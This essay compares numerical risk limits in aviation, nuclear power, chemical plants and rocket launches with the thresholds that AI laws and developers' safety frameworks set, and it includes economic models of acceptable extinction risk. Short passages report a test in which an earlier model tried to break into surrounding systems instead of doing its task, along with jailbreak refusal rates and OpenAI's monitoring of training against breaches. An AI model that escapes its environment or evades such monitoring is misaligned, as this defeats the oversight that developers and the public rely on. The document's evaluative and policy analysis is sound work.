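| Nuclear plant, United States | 1 in 2 million per year | Death of an average person nearby in a reactor accident | Federal Railroad Administration |
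| Rocket launch, United States | 0.0001 per launch | Expected casualties among the general public | eCFR |
| Rocket launch, United States | 1 in 1 million per launch | Chance that a particular member of the public becomes a casualty | eCFR |

These numbers are hard to compare because their units differ. The aviation limit is by far the lowest, but it covers one flight hour and one kind of failure. European certification guidance explains where this limit came from. Serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion per flight hour.

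An aircraft that flew every hour of the year would therefore have a yearly chance of up to about 1 in 114,000 of suffering a particular one of these failures, and about 1 in 1,100 of suffering at least one of the 100. Pilot error and bad weather would add to that risk. So a developer who promised "aviation-level safety" for an AI system would need to say how many kinds of failure the promise covered and over what period.

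In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to people's existing risk of prompt death from accidents. That background risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. A limit of this kind becomes stricter as everyday life becomes safer, provided that the regulator updates it. However, it does not restrict how many industries may each add 0.1%, and a thousand of them would double the background risk.

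The Commission also has an objective that serious damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years at a site. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths and serves as a proxy for harm to the public, much as a capability threshold does for AI. Finland and France set a binding limit that is ten times stricter.

### Between intolerable and broadly acceptable

British regulators require companies to reduce any risk between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the safety it adds is worth.

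Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new safety system would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing an expected 0.5 deaths. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is $5 million. If the system costs $8 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company must install it unless $8 million is grossly disproportionate to $5 million. If the regulator set the limit at three times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to $15 million.

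The effort required to reduce risk changes at the two boundaries. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, calls for action almost regardless of cost when risk is above the upper limit. In the broadly acceptable region, a company can usually rely on up-to-date codes and established good practice. A new technology has little established practice to follow, so this option is of limited use there.

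ALARP gives companies a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met the limit. Koessler and colleagues report that critics consider the principle vague and say it can discourage innovation. It is vague, because "grossly disproportionate" has no fixed numerical meaning, but applying a precise ratio would still depend on uncertain estimates of risk.

HSE calls its limits guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says that the upper ones rarely determine a decision. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, far below the 1-in-1,000 limit. HSE may act even when the average risk is broadly acceptable. In the late 1990s, domestic and other uses of gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, but HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were putting tenants at risk to save money on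 simple safety checks.

Regulators also consider the cost of avoiding a risk when they set a limit. HSE normally advises planners against new housing where the yearly risk of death from a nearby chemical plant would exceed 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than changing an existing site. By the same reasoning, if withdrawing an AI system that people depend on would be costly, its developer should meet a stricter standard before release than afterwards.

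### Individual risk, societal risk and the F–N curve

Most of the limits above concern individual risk, the yearly probability that a hazard kills a particular exposed person. Societal risk is the yearly probability that a single event kills at least a given number of people. A hazard can be low on one measure and high on the other.

In a city of 100,000 people, a hazard might give each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. If it kills people separately, the city can expect one death every ten years. If it can only kill everyone at once, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that the whole city dies, and otherwise no one does. The two cases have the same individual risk and expected deaths but different societal risk.

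The opposite can happen with an oil pipeline that avoids large cities but passes close to a village. Few people could die in any one accident, so societal risk is low, but the villagers may face an unacceptable individual risk. The Federal Railroad Administration survey uses this example to argue for limits on both individual and societal risk.

Regulators plot societal risk on an F–N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill at least N people. Both axes usually rise in multiples of ten. For example, a hypothetical plant might have three possible accidents: a fire that kills 10 people (1 in 1,000 per year), an explosion that kills 60 (1.5 in 10,000 per year) and a gas release that kills 200 (1 in 10,000 per year).

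| Deaths, N | Accidents that kill at least N | Yearly frequency, F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fire, explosion, gas release | 1 in 800 |
| 50 | Explosion, gas release | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100 | Gas release | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500 | None | 0 |

The curve's height at N is the probability of an accident that kills N or more people. At N = 50 the height is 1 in 4,000, which exceeds HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. Neither the explosion nor the gas release would exceed the limit alone, so an operator who assessed each accident separately would wrongly conclude that the plant met it.

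A regulator can draw the limit as a line on the same graph, and the plant exceeds the limit if its curve rises above the line at any point. How steeply the line should fall as N increases depends on whether deaths in one event should count for more than the same number of deaths in separate events.

HSE based its 50-death limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to the surrounding population, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. An open political decision is better evidence of acceptance than wages or habits, although the residents did not make this decision. HSE applies the limit to a single major industrial activity, such as one company's chemical works or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It warns that the figure may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a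 stadium.

### Limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people

Regulators disagree much more about the acceptable probability of large accidents than about that of individual deaths. The table applies formulas from the Federal Railroad Administration survey to an accident with at least 1,000 deaths.

| Limit | Where it applies | Highest tolerable frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 1 in 10,000 |
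| Hong Kong | Hazardous installations | 1 in 1 million |
| NFPA 59A, a US fire-safety standard | Liquefied natural gas plants | 1 in 1 million |
| Belgium | Hazardous installations | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | Fixed installations | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland | Fixed installations and each 100 meters of road tunnel | 1 in 1 billion |

The highest limit is 100,000 times the lowest. Britain and Switzerland also set a lower level, below which they treat the risk as negligible. For 1,000 deaths, this level is 1 in 10 million in Britain and 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland. Koessler and colleagues give 1 in a million for Britain, which does not match the survey's formula. Hong Kong and Belgium accept no risk of an accident that kills more than 1,000 people, but an operator cannot easily prove that the risk is zero.

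Part of the variation comes from what each limit covers. A Swiss tunnel 10 kilometers long has 100 sections, each with its own limit, so the whole tunnel could reach 1 in 10 million. That is still 1,000 times stricter than the British figure, so much of the disagreement seems to reflect different judgments about how much disaster risk is acceptable. Anyone borrowing a disaster limit for AI can find support for almost any number, and should have to explain the choice.

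Limits per kilometer also perversely allow the operator of a longer route to impose more total risk. The survey instead recommends a single limit for the whole route.

### How the FAA merged three launch limits

American launch rules show how much a change of scope can matter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the expected number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries) from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. Until 2016, each hazard had its own limit of 30 in a million per launch. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (FAA, 2016) replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

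The total hardly changed, since the three separate limits of 30 added up to 90, but the limit for a launch with one dominant hazard more than tripled. FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* describes a Falcon 9 launch with an estimated 86 expected casualties per million launches. Almost all of this risk came from debris, and it was high mainly because the first stage would fly back to Cape Canaveral. The estimate was nearly three times the old debris limit but would have met the combined limit.

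The FAA also expressed the limit to one significant figure, because the estimates are too uncertain to justify more. A calculated total of up to 149 in a million now rounds down to 100 and passes, so rounding raised the effective limit by more than the merger did.

The FAA copied its original figure of 30 from a US Air Force limit. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force concluded that it could raise the limit to 100 for all three hazards without harming public safety, and the FAA later followed. The launch record was weak support for the change, because even if 5,000 launches had each used the full original allowance for all three hazards, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.45.

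The 2016 rule also gave launch and reentry separate limits, so the total for an orbital mission that includes both can now reach 200 in a million. The engineering company ACTA objected that this left out the risk from a spacecraft that fails in orbit and later falls to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed that it does not count this risk and explained that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

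Merging limits can also make them stricter. In 2016, an expendable rocket could expose any one person to a risk of up to one in a million from each of the three hazards. Under the rules in eCFR, the limit is now one in a million for all three combined. For a person exposed equally to each hazard, the highest total risk allowed is now a third of what it was.

### Risks imposed on other people

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that a benefit to some people does not by itself justify a risk to others. He is objecting to most risk-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's benefits, subtracts everyone's expected losses and approves the activity if the result is positive. If a factory earns its owners $20 million and imposes an expected loss of $5 million on its neighbors, this method would approve it, even though the neighbors have been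 given no reason to accept the danger.

Hansson starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this right would forbid almost everything, including driving, which slightly endangers pedestrians. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in 1974. Hansson accepts it and allows exceptions only where the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition if most people gain from a transport system whose risks they share.

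Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that when total benefits exceed total losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But this does not help the losers unless they are actually paid, and money paid after a death comes too late for the person who died. Paying people in advance for the risk would be fairer, especially if they were free to refuse.

Another reply is that somebody who loses from one project will gain from others, so a society that always chooses the largest total benefit may leave nearly everyone better off over many decisions. This is persuasive when the risks fall on different people each time, but much less so for a community that lives beside the chemical plant, the freight line and the waste site.

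Regulators' limits on individual risk provide a partial answer. HSE says its upper limit is based mainly on equity, while utility dominates below it. Large benefits to the rest of the country therefore do not normally justify exposing one person to a very high risk. Yet HSE sets the limit for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", a justification that Hansson finds insufficient. The limit caps their risk but does not require that they gain anything from bearing it.

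Hansson's criterion is more useful for finding what is wrong with a decision than for setting a number, since people will disagree about whether a system of risk-taking is fair. But it considers who bears the risk and what they receive, which the expected-loss calculation omits. These questions are difficult for AI developers to answer. A plant operator can find the nearest house and calculate the risk to the people in it, but a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may harm people anywhere in the world, including many who have never used the model.

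## Thresholds that laws and companies apply to AI

Limits for chemical plants and rocket launches specify a harm and how often it may occur. The laws that cover AI describe the harm in some detail, but they mostly use words such as "material" and "acceptable" in place of a frequency.

| Law | Harm or standard | Wording on likelihood | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" risk | Since January 2026 |
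| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | The same as California | The same as California | From January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | "Acceptable", after a safety margin | Since August 2025, to companies that sign |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
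| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain | Driving without a human in control | At least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" | In stages |

### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so one developer could count a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 while another ignored anything below 1 in 20.

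The definition of harm is narrower than the headline figures suggest, because the incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant therefore falls outside the cyberattack category, however much damage it does. Damage from separate incidents is not added together, so a hundred autonomous attacks that each did $100 million of damage would not meet the definition, even though the total would be $10 billion.

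California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the thresholds they use and follow that framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not forbid the release of a model above some level of risk, so the state enforces thresholds that companies set themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that new legislation increasingly relies on such frameworks to hold companies to account. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's choices in implementing the law have consequences for AI governance elsewhere, so how strictly the state reads these frameworks could matter well beyond its borders.

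New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and aligned the definition of harm with California's.

The abandoned ban set no numerical threshold, but courts might have come close to supplying one. In negligence cases, American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. A court that applied this test to an AI release would have had to estimate the probability of harm, or at least explain why it could not.

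### Acceptable risk in European law

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each such risk, based on what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. Probability estimates are optional. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may develop or sell the model only if it finds them all acceptable.

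Before deciding, the company must add a safety margin to allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that understate its ability, and safeguards that users get around. For example, if a company believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and that its past test results have been up to 15 points too low, it should add protections once a model scores 45%.

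Companies seldom know their own errors that well. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. A year later, the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not produce such predictions confidently. Anthropic (2026) lists both points in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

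OpenAI applies a margin to its thresholds but does not quantify it. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with both SB 53 and the EU Code, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Poor tests make it harder to rule out a crossing, so this rule gives the company a reason to improve its tests.

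Article 9 of the AI Act applies to a different group of systems, those legally classed as "high-risk", which include software for hiring and for medical devices. The provider must reduce each risk as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This wording is stricter than Britain's ALARP principle in one respect. ALARP lets a company refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, whereas Article 9 mentions only feasibility. Article 9 is looser on the remaining risk, because it sets no upper limit like those British regulators use.

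Providers were originally due to comply from August 2026 for systems with listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so there is no enforcement record yet to show what "acceptable" means in practice.

### Careful drivers and court orders

The British standard for automated vehicles comes closest to being statistically testable. The 2024 Act requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims: authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim is more demanding than RAND's scenario of cars 10% safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The second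 limits marginal risk relative to a stated baseline, which is roads without the vehicles.

Crash statistics cover all drivers, so turning the first condition into a number requires estimating how often careful drivers crash. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If careful drivers had 40% fewer crashes (an invented figure), the limit would be about 2.3. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would meet it easily, but a car 10% safer than average, at 3.4, would fail.

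Comparing automated vehicles with a careful and competent human driver works because people have been driving for a century and the harm is frequent enough to count. There is no comparable human benchmark for a system that can search thousands of programs for flaws at once.

Anthropic proposed a draft US bill in October 2026 that provides for court-ordered blocks. A power to block goes further than the duty to publish in SB 53, but a judge would still have to set a threshold for how strong the evidence of danger must be, probably while experts for the two sides disagreed about how likely the danger was.

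### From a test result to a release

Because the laws leave so much to the companies, most thresholds are in company documents. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could base these thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the deployment setting. Koessler and colleagues describe how companies increasingly chose capabilities.

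OpenAI begins with automated tests that have predetermined warning scores. It runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. If the model has reached a High or Critical level, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and company leaders make the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

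The process thus uses measurements to inform a final judgment. OpenAI published some encouraging measurements for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the model refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that asked for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models a hard task and an opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

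Neither result is a probability of harm, which also depends on how many people try to jailbreak the model, what they want to attack, and whether other safeguards catch them. If every jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent. OpenAI has not said what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

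OpenAI also has two definitions of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its newer governance framework uses the legal figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but leaves out the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts. In the newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the section on accepting risk doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

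Qualitative thresholds leave companies discretion. The 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a model with Critical abilities until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached it, the company was still promising the revision. OpenAI paused some of the training, strengthened its protections and limited access, but outsiders cannot check those protections against a Critical standard because the framework doesn't contain one.

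The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar pattern. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Before general release, an internal body must find that the case adequately shows the company has reduced the increased likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. The standard is expressed in terms of likelihood, but the framework does not specify what level is acceptable.

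Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the steps needed to cause them. If a model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios, Meta would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, Meta would keep it internal until safeguards had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what other available tools can do, but the threshold is not numerical.

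Google once had a rule that looked more like the break-even formula. Its 2018 principles allowed a project with a material risk of harm to proceed only where the company believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though a very vague one.

Anthropic has gone furthest toward expressing risk in numbers. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports that "quantify risk" across all its deployed models. The same version dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model outgrew the company's ability to control it, Axios reported. The company's summary of the new version does not give the level of estimated risk that would prevent a release. Publishing the estimate is still useful because readers can object that a specific probability is too high, which they cannot do with the phrase "sufficiently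 minimized".

### What OpenAI changed after its training pause

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 involved models that were still in testing, which exposed a gap in thresholds that apply mainly at release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for the latest models meant for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

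The company now requires evidence of good behavior throughout training as well as before release. It also requires stronger isolation for programs that models write and run, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the training and evaluations it covers.

Unlike the release standard, the monitoring rules include exact limits. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the DNS incident of 20 September, training continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Outsiders can compare this with the deadline only because OpenAI published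 it. If the alert was for a likely breach of this kind, the company missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI extended the approach in later announcements. It says that a model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release, and that frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under these stricter standards.

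In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share. It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and letting developers pass the first threshold only if they can show that people can still monitor the model. Perplexity is easier to compare between companies than a judgment about hacking skills, provided they all measure it on the same text. But it is a less direct measure of potential harm, since two models with the same score may differ greatly in how they behave and who can use them. The proposal does not specify an acceptable probability of losing control.

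### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue for stating the acceptable level of risk because a capability threshold does not specify it. A company that sets one limit for hacking skills and another for biology may unintentionally accept ten times as much risk in one area as in the other. If it measures both risks in expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can see the difference and direct its safety spending accordingly. They concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this difference, but a threshold adds a commitment to act on the estimates.

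A threshold also fixes the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows the result. A company with a finished product has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it finds is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard risk management guards against this by setting the criteria at the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyzes particular risks. The paper finds that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from such established methods.

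Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm, to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that society will accept a release that adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack killing at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that 20 groups a year would like to carry one out and 5% of them could get past the model's safeguards. On average, one group a year would then get the model's full help, so that help may raise the group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000. If better safeguards let through only 0.5% of the groups, the developer could release a model that raises a group's chance of success by up to 1 in 1,000.

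The developer still has to find out which test scores correspond to that much help, which is probably the hardest step. It can then test each new model against a fixed score without revisiting the argument about terrorists.

#### Unreliable estimates

Nobody knows the true values of these inputs. If there are 200 such groups instead of 20, the permitted amount of help falls tenfold. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

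Whether a capability threshold is too strict or too lax depends on how many attackers there are. A company that sets a threshold without estimating that number is still assuming one, but has not examined the assumption. Writing the estimate down also shows which unknown matters most.

Capability thresholds are not always easy to measure either, and their advantage seems to shrink as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgments than it would like. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. In April it had to clarify that another version of the research threshold referred to doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

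#### Incentives to estimate low

When the acceptable risk is fixed in advance, developers that want to deploy are under pressure to lower their risk estimates instead. A developer that needs an estimate below 1 in 10,000 can get one by assuming fewer attackers or better safeguards, and an outsider would struggle to prove those assumptions wrong.

Capability tests are open to the same pressure, because a tester who makes little effort will underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's skills, such as letting it reason step by step, although it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. The omission was probably an oversight, but a company trying to pass its own test could do the same on purpose. Capability tests are at least easier for an outsider to repeat.

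Outside review is the remedy in both cases. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. This is better than leaving the choice to the people who want to release the model, but weaker than oversight by a regulator that can demand the underlying data.

#### General-purpose use

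Aviation regulators could divide their limit among about 100 catastrophic failures because an aircraft has one purpose. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different aims, and no risk model will include everything they might do. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios. That is sensible for setting a threshold on, say, biological skills, but the total risk estimate will be too low because it omits the scenarios nobody thought of.

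The skills that made GPT-6 Astra dangerous also help defenders repair software, so a limit on harm alone could block a release that would reduce harm overall. Koessler and colleagues take benefits into account when they choose the level of acceptable risk. That may be enough for a tool with one purpose, but if a model's uses keep changing after release, someone would have to revisit the level regularly. Those revisions would make it easier to adjust the level to justify a decision after the fact, which setting it in advance helps prevent.

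This objection is harder to answer than the one about unreliable estimates. It is a reason to use risk thresholds for specific, well-studied dangers and to be skeptical of any figure meant to cover everything a model might do.

#### Value judgments

Setting a risk threshold means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Companies make the same decisions when they set capability thresholds, but don't state them. When OpenAI judges that risks are sufficiently minimized, for example, it accepts some chance of harm to people who never agreed to that risk. Critics can fairly say that engineers have no special authority to make these decisions, but that objection applies to both kinds of threshold.

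Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define the limits, and encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. Legislators have so far declined to define them. California's lawmakers specified a number of casualties and a sum of money, which are also value judgments, so they probably left out a probability more because of industry resistance and the difficulty of estimating it than because they were reluctant to make moral choices.

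### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that the chance of an AI system causing human extinction should be no more than one in 100 million, and perhaps much lower. He draws on the example of nuclear power, where operators must show regulators by detailed analysis that a severe accident is very improbable. He argues that the limit for extinction should be stricter because extinction would be far worse than a meltdown.

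How much stricter the limit for extinction should be depends on how one scales the harm. A limit of 1 in 100 million is 10,000 times lower than the American objective for damage to a reactor core, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so if the limit falls in proportion to the deaths, a 10,000-fold gap is right only if core damage is as bad as 800,000 deaths. Core damage is normally far less bad than that, so proportional scaling would require a limit stricter than 1 in 100 million.

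HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Scaled down in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes about 1 in 800 billion a year for extinction. HSE warns against applying its figure to very different dangers, and extinction is very different from an industrial accident. Still, the comparison suggests that Russell's figure of one in 100 million is not extreme by the standards of older industries. It looks strict as an individual risk, since it is 100 times lower than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but lenient as a limit on deaths in a single event. At that probability, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 80.

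The short form of the proposal doesn't specify the unit of exposure. If the limit applies to each model, a hundred releases could together carry a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If it applies to the whole industry each year, developers would have to share it. The limit also covers only extinction, so a disaster that killed a billion people would need a separate limit. Benefits aren't considered either, so a model that would probably cure most cancers faces the same limit as one that writes slightly better advertisements.

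Demonstrating compliance would be even harder. Nuclear engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable components. Russell's supporters could reply that this is a reason not to build the system, since whoever creates the danger has the burden of proof. That reply is consistent, but people who accept the limit should acknowledge that it bans the system until someone can calculate the risk.

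### Adding different risks into one decision

A company may have separate thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but it makes one decision about release. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of up to $10 million a year in each category. Model A's expected loss is $9 million in each, while Model B's is $12 million from cyberattacks and zero from the other three. Model A passes every test and Model B fails one, although A's total of $36 million is three times B's.

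The EU Code and Article 9 both address this by calling for a judgment on the overall risk as well as on each part. The FAA solved a simpler version of this problem when it merged its limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, because it could measure all three in casualties. For AI, the first difficulty is finding a common unit.

SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per casualty. That is twice the usual value of a statistical life, even though the casualties include injuries. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies very roughly $100 million per casualty. Nobody seems to have intended these figures as exchange rates. A company that used them that way would give deaths about five times as much weight under OpenAI's framework as under SB 53, which could change which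 of two models looked safer.

Some harms have no accepted numerical value. OpenAI's governance framework lists election interference among its systemic risks, but the company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no tiers for it. It also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. An overall judgment must therefore combine two categories that the company can measure to some degree with two that it mostly cannot. Leaving out the unmeasured categories treats their risk as zero, while assigning them a large precautionary value could let a guess outweigh all the evidence about the others.

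If four catastrophes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one ranges from 1%, if they always happen together, to 4%, if no two ever do. Expected losses are easier to combine, because they add up to the same total however the catastrophes are correlated.

A company that assesses each category separately also counts the same benefits more than once. If Model A brings benefits worth $20 million a year, a reviewer who looks only at cyberattacks will approve it, because the expected loss from them is $9 million. The reviewers for weapons, manipulation and loss of control will also approve it, because each counts the same $20 million. But the expected losses from all four categories total $36 million a year, so the approved model has an expected net loss of $16 million a year.

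## How much extinction risk the economic models accept

Stuart Russell's proposed limit on the chance of human extinction, one in 100 million, does not account for what people might gain from AI. Calculations that include those gains give far higher limits. The economist Charles Jones gets limits of about 2% and higher, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets 97% in the simplest case.

Both use a form of the break-even rule. Suppose that extinction has a value of zero and that the future with AI would be k times as good as the future without it. If x is the chance that AI causes extinction, going ahead is better when (1 − x)k is greater than 1, so the break-even probability is

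x* = 1 − 1/k

The highest acceptable extinction risk, x*, depends on k, which is how many times as good AI would make the future. x* is just under 5% if AI would make the future 5% better, 50% if it would make it twice as good, and 97% if it would make it 35 times as good. Most of the argument is about how large k is and whose future it describes.

### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

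Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who must decide once whether to use an advanced AI. Without it, consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) grows by 2% a year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a chance δ that everyone dies at the outset. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each year, gives later years less weight, and uses the AI if δ is below

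δ* = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

To calculate the two values, Jones needs to know how good a year of life is at each level of consumption. A value of $10 million for the remaining life of a 40-year-old American comes to about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes. Jones therefore gives a year of life today a value of 6, with death at zero. At other levels of consumption c, measured as a multiple of today's, the value is

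u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The constant ū makes today's value equal 6. Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is high, people gain little from becoming richer, so they have little reason to risk their lives for it.

| Consumption | Value of a year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
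| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times | 10 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | No upper limit | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now.

Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and discounts later years by another 1%. With γ = 2, an endless stream of the best possible years is then worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people fall short of this maximum by a total of 25, which leaves 325. With AI, they get rich sooner and fall short by only 8, which leaves 342. The cutoff δ* is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. It is 1.9% with γ = 3 and 35% with γ just above 1.

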